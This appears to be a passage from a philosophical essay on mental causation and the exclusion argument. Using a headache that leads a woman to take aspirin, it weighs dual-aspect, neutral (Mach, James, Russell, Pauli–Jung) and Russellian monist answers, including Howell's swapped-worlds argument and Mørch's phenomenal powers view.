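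If the mental and physical aspects are really different, a complete neural description would leave something out, and the relevance question becomes whether the headache moved her hand in virtue of the feature left out. Le Bihan's argument about where to locate the causing also applies here. He used it to show that aspects are not properties, but it relies only on the mental and the physical being distinct, so it applies equally to the primitive aspects he prefers. He rejected the idea that a neutral property does all the causing because its mental and physical properties would then be idle. Hashemi says that the dual-aspect property does all the causing, and has to explain why its aspects are not idle in the same way.

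The best reply is to deny that the neural aspect is enough to move the hand. Physiologists may be able to predict the movement from a neural description, but being able to predict an effect from a feature doesn't show that the feature produces it. An engineer with only a thermometer can predict when a sealed, rigid tank of gas will burst, because the pressure, which bursts the tank, rises with the temperature. Similarly, physiologists tracing the process from the brain to the arm may be following a series of whole events that their instruments detect only through the neural aspect. Since that aspect never occurs without the mental one, no observation shows what it would do alone. This reply is compatible with closure for events, because each whole event counts as physical on Papineau's definition.

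Engineers know that pressure is responsible in the tank case because they can vary it separately, for instance by pumping in more gas at the same temperature. Nobody can vary the hurting while keeping the neural activity the same, so the reply lacks this kind of evidence. The neural description also captures differences that the woman's experience does not, since slight changes in firing that she could not feel might alter exactly how her fingers close. As panpsychists, Benovsky and Hashemi could answer that these details have a mental side too, but that would not be the pain she feels. The reply therefore makes it possible that her pain contributes but gives no positive reason to believe that it does.

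If the aspects are two descriptions of the same facts, a dual-aspect monist can give the same easy answer to the relevance question as identity physicalists, but then has to explain how dual-aspect monism differs from identity physicalism.

Davidson's view differs from identity physicalism because he identifies only individual mental events with physical ones, whereas identity physicalists also identify the property of hurting with a neural property. But his critics can then ask which of an event's properties matter to its effects, unless he also denies that events have such properties. Benovsky would answer that physicalists give priority to the neural description, while he gives priority to neither. If both descriptions cover the same facts, though, he and the physicalists differ only in how they rank the descriptions, not in what they think moved the hand. Hashemi can say that the neural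 description is only partial, whereas physicalists expect a finished one to be complete. That is a substantial disagreement about the headache, but it commits him to a real difference between the aspects, so he has to show that what the neural description leaves out makes a difference to the hand's movement.

On Benovsky's anti-realist reading, neither the neural description nor the woman's experience reveals what the headache is in itself. He could therefore deny that the aspects are separate features of the event without accepting the physicalist's claim that the event is neural. But then the headache's unknown nature moves her hand, and while it remains unknown, nobody can say whether it does so because of anything that makes her head hurt.

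## Putting a neutral reality before both aspects

Neutral monists say more than Benovsky about what underlies the mental and physical aspects of a headache. They hold that both aspects are made of the same neutral elements, and they also revise the idea of cause that the exclusion argument relies on. The physicist Wolfgang Pauli and the psychologist Carl Gustav Jung later proposed a different neutral reality, a whole that divides into mind and matter.

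### One element in two groups

Ernst Mach, a physicist who also studied perception, wanted scientists to describe how things depend on one another, as the quantities in an equation do, and stop looking for things that produce other things. His elements are colours, sounds, warmth and the like. In a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says a colour is a physical object when we consider how it depends on a light source or temperature, and a sensation when we consider how it depends on the retina. The colour is the same in both cases, and only the "direction of investigation" differs.

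Mach therefore denied that bodies produce sensations. When the woman looks at her aspirin, the white she sees is part of both the tablet and her view of it. In his view, the tablet's white can't cause her sensation of white because they are the same thing.

William James took the same approach with what he called pure experience. He wrote that a sheet of paper and someone's seeing it are two names for one fact. We call that fact paper when we trace its connections to the desk and the drawer, and a perception when we trace its connections to the person's other thoughts. No influence has to pass from the paper to the mind at the last step, because at that point the paper and the perception are the same thing.

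Pain fits this scheme less neatly than colour does. The white belongs to the tablet as well as to the woman's view of it, but her ache does not seem to be part of any object she could look at. A neutral monist has to locate the ache in the brain to count it as both physical and mental.

### Russell's two kinds of law

Russell, in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), explains the two groupings with photographs of stars. When an astronomer exposes a photographic plate to the night sky, something happens at the plate for every star it records. Each of these events belongs to two collections. One contains all the events at that place, whichever star they come from, and Russell calls it a perspective. The other contains all the events connected with a single star, such as Sirius, wherever they occur. Russell proposes that, to a first approximation, this second collection is Sirius. Physicists study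 collections of the second kind, while psychologists study perspectives at places where there is a living brain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Russell later counted what we perceive among the events that make up the brain. On that version, the woman's ache can also belong to two groups.

| | The brain story | The headache story |
|---|---|---|
| What accompanies the ache | The other events that make up that region of her brain | The sight of the bottle and her memory of an earlier tablet |
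| Which laws apply | Laws about matter, which treat the whole group as a unit | Laws about single sensations and what she has learned to connect with them |
| What the laws explain | The signals that reach her arm | Why she picks the aspirin and not the cough syrup |

Russell saw nothing mysterious in physical events causing mental ones, or mental events causing physical ones. In his example, he receives a letter inviting him to dinner, understands it, and goes to the right house at the right time. The letter is physical, his understanding is mental, and his walk is physical. Since all three consist of the same sort of event, he thought we should find out by trial whether to look for a physical or a mental cause. For example, doctors of his day were having some success in treating delusions by looking for hidden wishes, but they still explained dementia by damage to the brain.

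Russell argued that psychological laws are distinctive because of the role the past plays in them. If you tell an Englishman that he has a smudge on his nose, he will wipe it off, but a Frenchman who knows no English will not. Russell uses the term "mnemic causation" when a person's history makes this kind of difference and nobody can find a relevant difference in the person's present bodily structure. Under such a law, past events and a present stimulus together produce a response. The woman's ache leads her to take the aspirin because aspirin has worked before. Someone with the same ache who had never heard of the drug would not take it.

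Mnemic laws gave Russell a reason to reject parallelism. If a mental chain matches a physical chain link for link, the same sort of causation must operate in both, and he saw no good reason to think that in physics the past acts directly on the present. A parallelist would have to suppose instead that everything the woman has learned about aspirin is always in her mind in some latent form, which Russell found very hard to believe.

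His account also leaves desire out of the causes of action. He compares desire to force in mechanics, as a convenient fiction that sums up a pattern of behaviour. A hungry animal is restless until it eats, so we say it wants food. On this account, to say that the woman wishes for relief is to say that the ache will keep her restless until something stops it. Her wish is not an additional cause of her hand's movement.

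### Whether physics has any use for causes

Nine years earlier, Russell (1912) had attacked the concept of cause itself in *On the Notion of Cause*. He observes that the word "cause" never occurs in advanced sciences such as gravitational astronomy. He calls the law of causality a relic that, like the monarchy, survives because people wrongly think it harmless.

His main argument concerns time. If a cause comes immediately before its effect, it must last for a while, because there is always another instant between any two. If it changes during that time, only its later part can come immediately before the effect, so we should discard the earlier part. The same reasoning applies to whatever is left, however much we cut away. If the cause does not change, it is strange that it should last for some time without producing its effect and then suddenly produce it.

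So there must be a gap between cause and effect, and something can always happen in the gap. In Russell's example, someone puts a penny in a ticket machine, and an earthquake upsets the machine before the ticket comes out. The woman's telephone might ring before she reaches the drawer. To guarantee the effect, we have to include the surroundings in the cause. But the more we include, the less likely the same cause is to occur twice, and a law of the form "same cause, same effect" becomes useless. Physicists instead use equations that specify how things are changing at each moment, given how everything else is arranged.

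If Russell is right that fundamental physics contains no causes, then physics offers no support for closure, which the exclusion argument relies on as it stands. And if causes belong only to rougher sciences and to everyday life, then "headaches lead people to take aspirin" seems to be as good a causal claim as "arsenic kills". PhilPapers' *Causal Eliminativism* notes that Russell later became more tolerant of causal language, and that present-day "neo-Russellians" take roughly this middle course, holding that causation is real but appears only above the level of fundamental physics.

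Defenders of the exclusion argument can reply by restating sufficiency without the word "cause":

1. The complete physical state of the woman and her surroundings, together with the laws of physics, fixes where her hand will be a second later.
2. Those laws do not mention hurting.
3. So, given the physical state, nothing about the position of her hand is left for the hurting to settle.

If physics involves chance, "fixes where her hand will be" becomes "fixes the probability of each place it could be". Either way, Russell's objection to causes does not undermine the argument, because he accepts that physicists use laws of this kind.

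The new conclusion, however, is weaker than the old one, because it leaves open whether the pain moved her hand. To rule that out, one must add that whatever the laws of physics fix has only the causes that appear in those laws, and there are reasons to doubt this. In classical mechanics, later states fix earlier ones as firmly as the reverse. The arrangement of the room after she has taken the tablet fixes the fact that her neurons fired, yet nobody concludes that the firing had no earlier cause. The state in the first premise must also cover everything within about 300,000 kilometres to rule out every interruption during that second, since nothing travels faster than light. Her neurons are a tiny part of that state and, strictly speaking, were never sufficient by themselves.

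The question remains whether the hurting makes any difference. Bennett's neurons-alone statement also avoids the word "cause". On that statement, if the neural activity had occurred without the pain, the hand would still have moved. The restated argument supports this for anyone who thinks the physical state could have occurred without the pain. A neutral monist may deny that it could, because the ache is one of the events that make up the brain. But Russell also came to hold that we learn from physics only the structure of the events outside our experience, not their qualities. If so, a different event with the same place in the structure would satisfy the same laws. He would have to say whether such an event could have taken the ache's place, which is the question Russellian monists take up.

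Russell's own view of everyday causes is too broad to settle the matter. In *The Analysis of Mind*, he describes men who leave a factory for dinner when the hooter sounds at noon. Hooters at other factories sound at noon too, and he concludes that they have "just as good a right to be called the cause". By this standard, the pain counts as a cause of the hand's movement, but when a fire melts wax, the smoke also counts as a cause of the melting. Most people would want to test the hooters by silencing them one at a time. If the men stay at their benches only when their own hooter is silent, the other hooters did not cause them to leave.

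### When one event answers to two sets of laws

Having two sets of laws for one event causes difficulty whether they agree or disagree. If physics predicts that the woman's hand will stay still, and the psychological law, which takes her history into account, predicts that she will reach for the bottle, one of the laws must be wrong. If the two always agree, the psychological law seems to add nothing to what physics already determines.

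Whether they could disagree depends on whether mnemic causation is basic. Imagine two women whose bodies, brains and surroundings are physically identical now, but only one has ever taken aspirin. If the past can act directly on the present, the woman who has taken it might reach for the bottle while the other does not. Closure would then fail, because identical physical states would lead to different movements. If the past acts only through the traces it leaves in the brain, as the biologist Richard Semon held in his theory of the "engram", the two women will behave alike.

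Russell left the question open but leaned towards traces. He knew that brain damage can destroy memories, but he pointed out that this proves only that the brain is necessary for memory, not that it is sufficient. Nobody in 1921 could find the difference between the brain of a man who remembered New York and that of a man who had never been there. Neuroscientists have come much closer since. In 2012, Susumu Tonegawa's group at MIT used light to reactivate cells that had been active while mice learned to fear one cage, and the mice froze in a different cage. Russell also called closure "only a hypothesis", but he thought it highly probable that the difference between the laws of living and dead matter was not ultimate.

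In any case, he found psychological laws too loose to compete with physical ones. A law of habit describes a tendency, and he thought that making it exact would require studying the nervous system, where repetition wears something like a river channel for later impulses. This avoids conflict, but only by making the psychological law a rough summary of the physical one. A rough summary can still be true and useful, and the neo-Russellian would say that all ordinary causal claims are rough summaries.

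Russell hoped for a single science whose laws would apply to individual events and from which both physics and psychology would follow. Neither the laws of physics nor those of psychology would then be redundant, since each set would cover part of a larger pattern. He conceded that we will probably never know enough to build this science. Without its laws, we can't tell whether they would include anything that makes an ache hurt.

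Mental images raise a further problem for Russell, who holds that sensations belong to both groupings but that images, such as the woman's picture of herself free of pain, belong only to psychology. He can distinguish images from sensations only by their causes. If her picture of relief helps to move her hand but belongs to no physical object, the physical account of the movement is incomplete. If it belongs to her brain, he has to give up the claim that images belong only to psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that his reliance on separate mental and physical laws led critics such as W. T. Stace to classify his early neutral monism as a form of dualism.

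### Whether the elements are neutral

Other critics suspect that the supposedly neutral elements of neutral monism are really mental. Mach called these elements sensations, James called them pure experience, and Russell began with sensations and images. Critics as different as Lenin and David Chalmers have raised this objection.

The three philosophers answered that a red patch is not mental in itself and becomes a sensation through its relations to other elements. We tend to think that a sensation of red consists of the patch and an act of being aware of it, but they said they could find no such act.

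This is easier to accept for red than for an ache. Many people can imagine a red patch that nobody sees, but an ache that nobody feels hardly seems to be an ache. If the element hurts by itself, it is mental and the theory is not neutral. If it does not, the hurting must come from how it combines with other elements. Chalmers objects that no arrangement of qualities guarantees that anyone is aware of them. The encyclopedia suggests a reply on Russell's behalf, that the woman's awareness of something consists in its having some complicated relation to the other events that make up her mind.

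That reply would help with mental causation. The hand's movement depends on how the ache relates to the rest of her mind, since the same ache among different memories would have led her to act differently. If hurting consists in such relations, it is relevant to what she does. But neuroscientists also trace relations among events when they describe how one part of the brain affects another. The closer hurting comes to being a pattern of this kind, the more it resembles something a neural description could capture, and the harder it is to say that neither aspect reduces to the other.

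### A whole that divides

Pauli and Jung's neutral reality has no parts at its deepest level, so they avoid building minds from neutral elements. Jung called this reality the *unus mundus*, or one world. The physicist Harald Atmanspacher and the philosopher of physics Dean Rickles developed the view in their book *Dual-Aspect Monism and the Deep Structure of Meaning* (2022). On their account, mind and matter arise when the whole divides, and neither reduces to the other or to the whole.

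Atmanspacher (2020), in *The Pauli–Jung Conjecture and Its Relatives*, states the idea with a distinction from quantum theory. Physicists say that a pair is in a product state if describing each member separately is enough to describe the pair. Two coins on a table are like this: one shows heads, the other shows tails, and nothing more needs saying. Entangled particles are different. In one entangled state, neither particle has a definite spin of its own, yet measurements of both along the same direction always give opposite results. If N is the neutral state, M a mental state, P a physical state and ⊗ the sign for a product, the conjecture comes to this:

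- Before the division: N ≠ M ⊗ P
- The division: N → M ⊗ P

The headache and the brain activity are not separate in the neutral state. They become separate when that state divides, and they match because they both come from it.

The quantum case also shows how a source can limit its results without fixing them. In 1964, John Bell found that if each particle carried its results from the start, and neither measurement affected the other, a certain combination of measured correlations could never exceed 2. Quantum theory allows values up to about 2.83, and experiments have repeatedly measured values above 2. Atmanspacher likewise denies that the neutral state is an ordinary common cause that fixes the mental and physical outcomes in advance.

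But this is an analogy. No one has measured anything like Bell's quantity for a pain and a brain, and Atmanspacher holds that the two are connected by meaning, which he does not expect statistics to capture. The mathematics supports the coherence of the idea that a whole could yield matching parts that do not act on each other, but it is not evidence that the headache and the brain activity are such parts.

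Atmanspacher applies causal laws only to what happens over time, and holds that mind and matter correlate without one coming before the other. So far, his account of the aspirin is the same as Spinoza's, except that he adds a neutral reality underlying mind and matter.

### Ordinary and extraordinary correlations

Atmanspacher distinguishes two kinds of correlation. Structural correlations are stable and repeatable, such as those between stress and blood pressure or between a headache and its brain activity. Induced correlations are irregular departures from this baseline. In some, mental and physical events that are usually unconnected seem connected. In others, a usual connection seems to lapse, as when people feel that they have left their bodies.

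The best-known induced correlations are those Jung called synchronicities. Atmanspacher (2018), in *Dual-Aspect Monism According to the Pauli-Jung Conjecture*, gives three conditions for them: one event is inward and the other outward, a direct causal link between the events would be absurd, and they share a meaning. If the woman's headache began just as her sister fell and hit her head in another country, Jung might have counted the two events as a synchronicity.

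The evidence for structural correlations is excellent, but it does not favour this theory, because physicalists, dualists and parallelists all expect pains to go with brain activity. The unusual correlations would set the theory apart, but the evidence for them is weak. Researchers in Freiburg have collected about 3,000 reports of exceptional experiences, and Atmanspacher says the reports fall statistically into the types the theory predicts. By design, the questionnaires cover what the experiences were like and not whether anything happened as described. They can therefore show how the reports cluster, but not that mind and matter were connected in an unusual way.

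Chance also produces striking coincidences. If something has a one-in-a-million chance of happening to a given person on a given day, it will happen to about 60 people a day in a country of 60 million. A list of reported coincidences means little unless researchers also know how many to expect by chance.

In one experiment, people inclined to report meaningful coincidences saw objects in random arrangements of dots significantly more often than chance would suggest. Atmanspacher calls this impressive support for his classification. The result fits at least as well with the simpler idea that these people tend to find patterns where there are none.

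He also predicts that the more meaningful an experience is, the harder it will be to reproduce. He is right that many real events happen only once. But because his theory implies that the most important cases will not recur in a laboratory, failed experiments provide little evidence for or against it.

### What an anaesthetic shows

A falling barometer precedes a storm because low air pressure causes both. Pushing the needle down by hand does not cause a storm. If two things go together only because they share a cause, changing one directly does not change the other.

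If a neutral state produced both the woman's pain and her brain activity in this way, a drug that altered her brain activity should leave her pain unchanged. But every day anaesthetists inject drugs into patients' veins, and the patients soon feel nothing. Similarly, when the woman takes aspirin for a headache, it acts on her body and the headache fades.

Clinical trials make it hard to believe the reply that the neutral state produced both the injection and the loss of feeling. Researchers use random numbers to decide which patients get a painkiller and which get a dummy pill, so the neutral state would also have to determine those numbers, and make them match what each patient later felt. *Best Way Forward or Unnecessary Detour?* (2023), an essay review of Atmanspacher and Rickles's book, raises a similar objection about blows to the head and psychedelic drugs. The reviewer compares the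 theory to Leibniz's harmony between mind and body and asks how so many divisions could stay coordinated. The reviewer favours idealism and takes paranormal phenomena seriously, but the objection does not depend on either view.

Entanglement does not help here. Nothing a physicist does to one particle of an entangled pair changes the overall frequency of each measurement result at the other. If pain and brain activity were correlated in that way, an anaesthetic would not change how often patients felt pain.

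Atmanspacher's own theory goes beyond a plain common-cause model by allowing mental and physical events to change the neutral reality as well. He writes that neither mind nor matter directly causes changes in the other, but that Pauli and Jung allowed each to affect the other indirectly. A physical event can change the neutral state, and that change can then lead to a change in the mind. Pauli modelled this on quantum measurement, which disturbs whatever it measures. Atmanspacher adds that insights must change the unconscious from which they arise, since otherwise psychoanalysis would be pointless. On this view, the anaesthetic alters the neutral reality, and the patient's experience changes with it.

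The reply deals with the test, but it fits badly with other parts of the theory. Atmanspacher uses this back-reaction to explain irregular correlations, and says that the regular, structural ones arise without it. Yet the effect of an anaesthetic is among the most regular known links between body and mind. He also calls the reaction uncontrollable, whereas anaesthetists control the depth of unconsciousness by adjusting the dose. And he places the neutral reality outside time, so it is hard to see how an injection at nine o'clock could change it. He could add a regular, controllable back-reaction to the theory, but he would need to explain how it works.

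An indirect influence is still a causal one and not a mere correlation, as when a switch turns on a lamp through a wire. If a drug affects experience through the neutral state, then the body acts on the mind in the sense that matters to a patient. The claim that body and mind never interact then means only that they do not interact directly.

Her pain might affect her hand by the same route, changing the neutral state, which would then alter her brain. But this would make a difference to her hand only if physical closure failed somewhere in her brain. Pauli's appeal to quantum measurement does not remove the difficulty, because a regular influence on the probabilities of measurement outcomes would also conflict with physics.

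A simpler reply is that the brain activity and the pain are sides of one state, so a drug that changes one side thereby changes the whole. The drug's effect then doesn't have to pass through the neutral reality to reach the pain. This explains anaesthesia well, but it treats the whole event as the cause and leaves open whether the event moves the woman's hand because it is painful.

Drugs cannot settle that question, because they change the brain activity along with the pain. Distraction and good news also change both when they ease a headache.

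## Making experience the basis of physical powers

Clinical trials and brain scans show what the woman's brain does. Russellian monists think no measurement could show more, because physicists describe matter only by its behaviour. These monists locate experience in what that description leaves out. On their view, pain is part of what gives the matter in nerve cells its powers, which is why physiologists have never found it acting on those cells as a separate force.

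### From charge to experience

The argument for this view starts from physics:

1. Physicists describe the basic constituents of matter only by their structure and their dispositions.
2. A thing can have a disposition only if some non-dispositional property grounds it.
3. The properties of experience are the only ones we know that could do this.
4. So the grounds are probably experiences or the ingredients of experiences.

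A physicist would explain an electron's negative charge by saying that electrons repel one another and attract protons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers shape a possible exception to this kind of explanation, since a ball's roundness seems to belong to the ball itself and not to consist in what the ball would do. But roundness consists in the arrangement of the ball's parts, so it is still structural. Leibniz made a similar point against Descartes, who had equated matter with extension.

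The need for a ground seems obvious in everyday cases. In Howell's example, a glass can't just be fragile. Something about it, such as the way its molecules bond, must make it liable to break. Philosophers who believe in "pure powers" deny that powers need a ground at the most basic level. They think that an electron's charge is a power to repel and attract, with nothing grounding it. Mørch discusses this as a challenge to the argument from physics to experience in *Does Dispositionalism Entail Panpsychism?* Pure powers have problems too, including one from physics that Giannotti (2026) raises in *Not So Powerful Pure Powers*.

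The everyday cases of the ball and the glass don't show how a ground could produce a disposition by itself. As Mørch points out in *Phenomenal Powers*, a soap bubble is round but has no disposition to roll. A ball rolls only if it is also solid and heavy, and solidity and heaviness are themselves dispositions. Its roundness therefore grounds its disposition to roll only in combination with other dispositions. At the most basic level there are no other dispositions to combine with, so the everyday cases are a weak model for grounding at that level.

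The argument for basing physical powers on experience relies on a lack of rival candidates. People know what a headache is like as well as what it makes them do, but they know electrons only by what electrons do. Panpsychists conclude that electrons have experiences, though probably very simple ones that are nothing like pain. Other Russellian monists prefer "protophenomenal" properties, which have no feel of their own but make up experiences when arranged in the right way. Either way, the conclusion is only probable, because the basis of physical powers could be something nobody has thought of.

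### Causing without adding a force

When a nerve cell in the woman's brain fires, charged sodium atoms flow into it and change the voltage across its membrane. A physiologist explains the flow by the charges. A Russellian monist agrees and adds that the charges have their effects because of their grounds. If the grounds of the matter in her brain together make up her headache, then the headache takes part in the process that the physiologist describes. Nobody knows, however, how the grounds would combine to form a headache.

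Grounding physical powers in experience doesn't change the forces that physics predicts. Two electrons a nanometre apart repel each other with a force of about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ newtons, and the force is the same if a feeling grounds their charge. The feeling would give the electrons their power to repel each other, rather than contribute part of the force as a third electron nearby would.

Russellian monists keep closure by making experience the ground of physical dispositions. An experience that raised the chance of a nerve cell releasing its transmitter from 0.50 to 0.51 would conflict with physics, but one that grounds the cell's tendency leaves the chance at 0.50 and explains why the cell has that tendency. Alter and Coleman (2018), in *Panpsychism and Russellian Monism*, admit that the view violates closure in one sense, because a causal explanation that mentioned only dispositions would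 be incomplete, leaving out their grounds. But physicists and physiologists would find no gap in their own explanations. The view is also compatible with closure on Papineau's definition of "physical", which covers anything that can be picked out without mental terms. The ground of charge can be picked out as whatever makes electrons repel one another, so it counts as physical even if it is also a feeling.

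Howell sets out several ways to use this picture against the exclusion argument, then criticises them. Russellian monists can deny distinctness by saying that there is only one property, such as a certain feeling, and a law about how things with that property behave. They can say that dispositions are not enough on their own, since they could not exist without grounds. Or they can deny that a disposition competes with its own ground. When a vase breaks, its fragility and its molecular structure both help to explain why, and nobody concludes that they are rival causes. Montessori, in *On Russellian Monism and Mental Causation*, holds that Russellian monism can accommodate mental causation as long as it is strictly monist, so that the mental and the physical both reduce to the hidden grounds.

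### Howell's three worlds

Howell thinks these replies fail to account for a division within the ground. He describes three possible worlds, using felt red and felt green as stand-ins for whatever simple experiences an electron might have.

| World | What felt red grounds | What felt green grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Red world | Negative charge | Not specified |
| Swapped world | Negative spin | Negative charge |
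| Shared world | Negative charge | Negative charge |

Felt red feels the same in the red world and the swapped world, but it has different effects. Felt red in the red world and felt green in the swapped world feel different, but a physicist could not tell them apart, because both make electrons repel one another. Howell infers that a ground must have one feature that accounts for how it feels and another for what it does. Calling the ground a single property does not help, since one can still ask which feature is responsible for the repulsion. The answer seems obvious in the shared world, where felt red and felt green have the same effects under the same laws. Something they have in common must explain those effects, and it cannot be their feel, which differs.

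He then restates the exclusion argument for grounds:

1. Each ground has two distinct and separable aspects. One accounts for its resemblance to other grounds in feel, and the other for its resemblance to them in effects.
2. Every physical event has a sufficient cause in virtue of the aspects that account for resemblance in effects.
3. Therefore, the aspects that account for resemblance in feel make no contribution of their own to the physical world.

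Appealing to protophenomenal properties does not avoid the argument, because it is just as easy to imagine worlds where the ingredients of red and green are swapped as worlds where the feelings are swapped.

A Russellian monist might reply that the ground has no second aspect. On this view, felt red grounds charge simply because the laws of nature give it that role, and other laws could have given it another. Howell answers that something about felt red must suit it to the role. Russellian monists posited grounds because they thought that a thing can't have a disposition unless something about it explains why. If felt red can ground repulsion without such an explanation, then an electron could repel other electrons without one too, and felt red would not be needed.

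Howell also considers an analogy that seems to count against him. Barack Obama had the powers of a president, but in another possible world Mitt Romney beat him and had the same powers. Nobody concludes from this that Obama lacked those powers in the actual world, so it seems wrong to conclude from the swapped world that felt red lacks power in the red world. Howell replies that this confuses things with properties. Obama had the powers, but not in virtue of being Obama, since in the world where Romney won he is still Obama and lacks them.

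Howell is right that a bill becomes law because the president signs it, and that it does not matter that the president is Obama. But this is because the United States Constitution describes an office that many people could hold. If it had instead named Obama president for life, his powers would have come from being Obama, even though the drafters could have named Romney. The comparison therefore supports Howell only if the laws of nature resemble the real constitution and not the imaginary one.

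### Whether the actual laws allow a swap

Alter and Coleman (2019), in *Russellian Monism and Mental Causation*, argue that Russellian monists can adopt laws of the second kind. Howell calls the two aspects of a ground separable. Alter and Coleman ask whether he means that it is metaphysically possible for one aspect to exist without the other, or that it is nomologically possible, given the actual laws.

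If he means metaphysical possibility, a Russellian monist can agree with him and still hold that felt red has effects. A cause need not guarantee its effect in every possible world. Aspirin relieves headaches, though under different chemical laws it might not, and chalk might instead. If the actual laws make felt red the ground of negative charge, electrons repel one another partly because of felt red, whatever happens in worlds with other laws.

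If he means nomological possibility, the conclusion is easier to draw. If felt green could replace felt red under the actual laws without changing what electrons do, the feeling would matter no more to those laws than the colour of a brick that breaks a window. But Russellian monists need not accept that this swap is possible. On their theory, the laws of nature include laws about which experiences ground which dispositions. If those laws allow only felt red to ground negative charge, the swapped world and the shared world both violate them.

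Alter and Coleman suspect that Howell's argument seems convincing because people move between the two kinds of possibility without noticing. People accept that the aspects could occur separately because they are thinking of other laws. They then conclude that the feeling causes nothing, which would follow only if the aspects could occur separately under our laws.

This reply shows that the three worlds do not prove felt red to be idle, but it doesn't show that felt red has any effect, because nobody knows whether the actual laws are as selective as the reply requires. Our world could be like the shared world. Hashemi quotes a passage in which Alter and Coleman allow for this and say that an electron might still act partly because of felt red, even if felt green could have had the same effect. Felt red would then be part of the cause, but its being red rather than green would be irrelevant.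 Likewise, if a pleasant feeling could have grounded the same dispositions in the woman's brain, her headache did not move her hand in virtue of hurting.

Howell's objection to unexplained grounding also survives. Alter and Coleman say that he cannot simply assert that a ground needs some further feature to suit it to its role, because this just denies that laws alone could determine the role. But Howell's reason is that Russellian monists themselves refuse to accept unexplained dispositions. They can consistently answer that dispositions need grounds but grounds need nothing further, though this makes the disposition no easier to understand. Knowing how the molecules in a glass bond helps to explain why it breaks, whereas knowing what red looks like does not help to explain why electrons repel one another. Alter and Coleman concede that if the grounding laws are contingent, they may seem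 as arbitrary as the laws dualists use to connect minds with brains.

### Worlds that no physicist could tell apart

Hashemi objects that Alter and Coleman have changed the example. Howell's argument concerns two physically indiscernible worlds. Every particle behaves the same way in both, the physical laws are the same, and only the experiences differ. Alter and Coleman distinguish the worlds by their laws about which experiences ground which dispositions. Hashemi replies that if those laws can differ while physical behaviour stays the same, then the experiences make no difference to that behaviour.

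He is right that no physicist could tell the worlds apart. Alter and Coleman do not deny this, because in their own example negative charge has the same effects in both worlds, owing to felt red in one and felt green in the other. But it does not follow that the experiences have no effects. The swapped world differs from the red world in both the experience and the law that connects it with charge, and the change in the law makes up for the change in experience.

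Two countries could have the same list of laws even though one's constitution names Obama as president and the other's names Romney. Someone who saw only the lists could not tell the countries apart, yet in the first country a bill that Romney signed would not have become law. A test of whether a feature matters should change that feature and keep the laws fixed. If the actual laws allow only felt red to ground negative charge, an electron that lost its felt red would stop repelling other electrons.

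Hashemi's rejoinder does reveal a weakness in the view that the link is contingent. Unlike a constitution, which anyone can read, a law that connects a feeling with a charge cannot be observed. Physicists learn about electrons only from their behaviour, which would be the same whichever feeling grounded it, and even if none did. So Alter and Coleman successfully defend the possibility that felt red matters, but no experiment could support the claim that it does. Any reason to connect a feeling with its effects has to come from the feeling itself.

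### Why pain repels

The experience of red seems unrelated to repulsion, but pain does seem closely connected to avoidance. Mørch argues that pain makes people try to avoid it because of how it feels, and that it does so with metaphysical necessity. On this view, which Mørch calls the phenomenal powers view, that feeling could not by its own nature have made people pursue it, whatever the laws of nature were.

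Mørch suggests remembering a strong pain, such as a bad toothache, as vividly as possible, and then trying to imagine that it makes someone seek it out purely because of how it feels. People do seek out pain for other reasons. They clean wounds to prevent infection, and masochists seem to pursue pain for the pleasure that comes with it. One can also imagine, at least at first, a law of nature that makes pain lead to dancing. But Mørch finds it inconceivable that the feeling itself could produce anything except an attempt to escape it. By contrast, even if we assume that a collision between billiard balls must have some effect, we can imagine that the second ball stays where it is.

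Mørch adds a thought experiment about Maya, a woman who has never been able to feel pain and knows almost nothing about it. After being cured, she touches an electrified wire to find out what pain is like. She is so curious that she endures it until the current stops, so she never observes pain making her withdraw. Mørch thinks Maya would still know that pain makes people try to avoid it unless they have some other motive. Maya would learn this from a single experience, whereas nobody could learn what billiard balls do without watching things collide.

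One objection to this argument is that "pain" simply means a state that people try to avoid, which would make the connection between pain and avoidance a matter of definition. Mørch replies that the connection becomes clearer when people pinch themselves and attend only to the feeling. Another objection is that experience or evolution has led people to associate pain with avoidance. But other associations do not make the alternatives inconceivable. For example, small children seem to expect objects to move as soon as something hits them, yet it is easy to imagine a delay.

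Pain asymbolia is a greater challenge. Patients with this condition report pain that does not hurt and have no inclination to avoid it. The philosopher Nikola Grahek concluded that ordinary pain combines a sensation with a feeling of unpleasantness, and that these patients have only the sensation. Mørch accepts this conclusion and restricts the argument to unpleasant pain. This restriction would make the argument trivial if "unpleasant" just meant "such that people try to avoid it". But Grahek also discusses reports of the opposite condition, in which patients felt something unpleasant that they could not describe any further. If those reports are accurate, unpleasantness is a feeling in its own right. Nobody has found a case in which someone had this feeling without any inclination to escape it.

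A more basic difficulty is that the argument assumes that pain has some effect in virtue of how it feels, and then asks what that effect would be. Philosophers who think that feelings have no effects will reject this assumption. Mørch suggests that an ideal observer could not conceive of pain without its effect, but admits that this is hard to check, because a pain strong enough to make the connection clear is also very distracting. Mørch also replies that pain seems to push us to avoid it, and that we should trust this appearance unless we have a reason not to. The exclusion argument is meant to provide such a reason. Russellian monism helps the phenomenal powers view here by explaining how pain could have physical effects without violating closure.

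The phenomenal powers view would also explain why people avoid pain and pursue pleasure. Mørch argues that this would be a lucky accident if the laws of nature could just as well have made pain attractive. In *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, Mørch applies similar reasoning to the fact that harmful things such as burning and suffocation are painful. *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?* defends an older argument of this kind by William James, but finds Mørch's version unsatisfactory as it stands.

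### From pain to the hand

Mørch argues that people don't avoid pain only because they believe it is a sign of danger, since they take painkillers even for headaches they know are harmless. On this view, the woman's headache makes her try to get rid of it because it hurts. Her belief that aspirin will help determines what she tries, but without the pain she would not have gone to the drawer.

But Mørch counts trying to take an aspirin as a mental event, distinct from taking one, and concedes that one can conceive of the attempt failing to move the hand even if nothing interferes. So far, the argument connects one mental event with another, which Spinoza could accept because he allows pain to cause a decision. To connect the pain to the hand's movement, one has to add the Russellian monist's claim that the pain and the attempt are the inner nature of processes in the woman's brain that physiologists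 observe as signals on their way to her arm.

The argument is also hard to extend from pains to electrons. Mørch observes that feelings such as pain give us our only clear idea of what a causal power could be. If other things have powers, either those powers are experiential, or nearly so, or we do not know what they are like. This makes panpsychism more attractive but does not show that any particular feeling is suited to make electrons repel one another. Even the powers of human colour experiences are uncertain. Mørch suggests that these experiences may have no effects apart from the beliefs that accompany them, or may have effects too weak to notice alongside stronger feelings. We can therefore still conceive of Howell's worlds, with felt red and felt green swapped, even if nobody can conceive of a similar swap between pain and pleasure.

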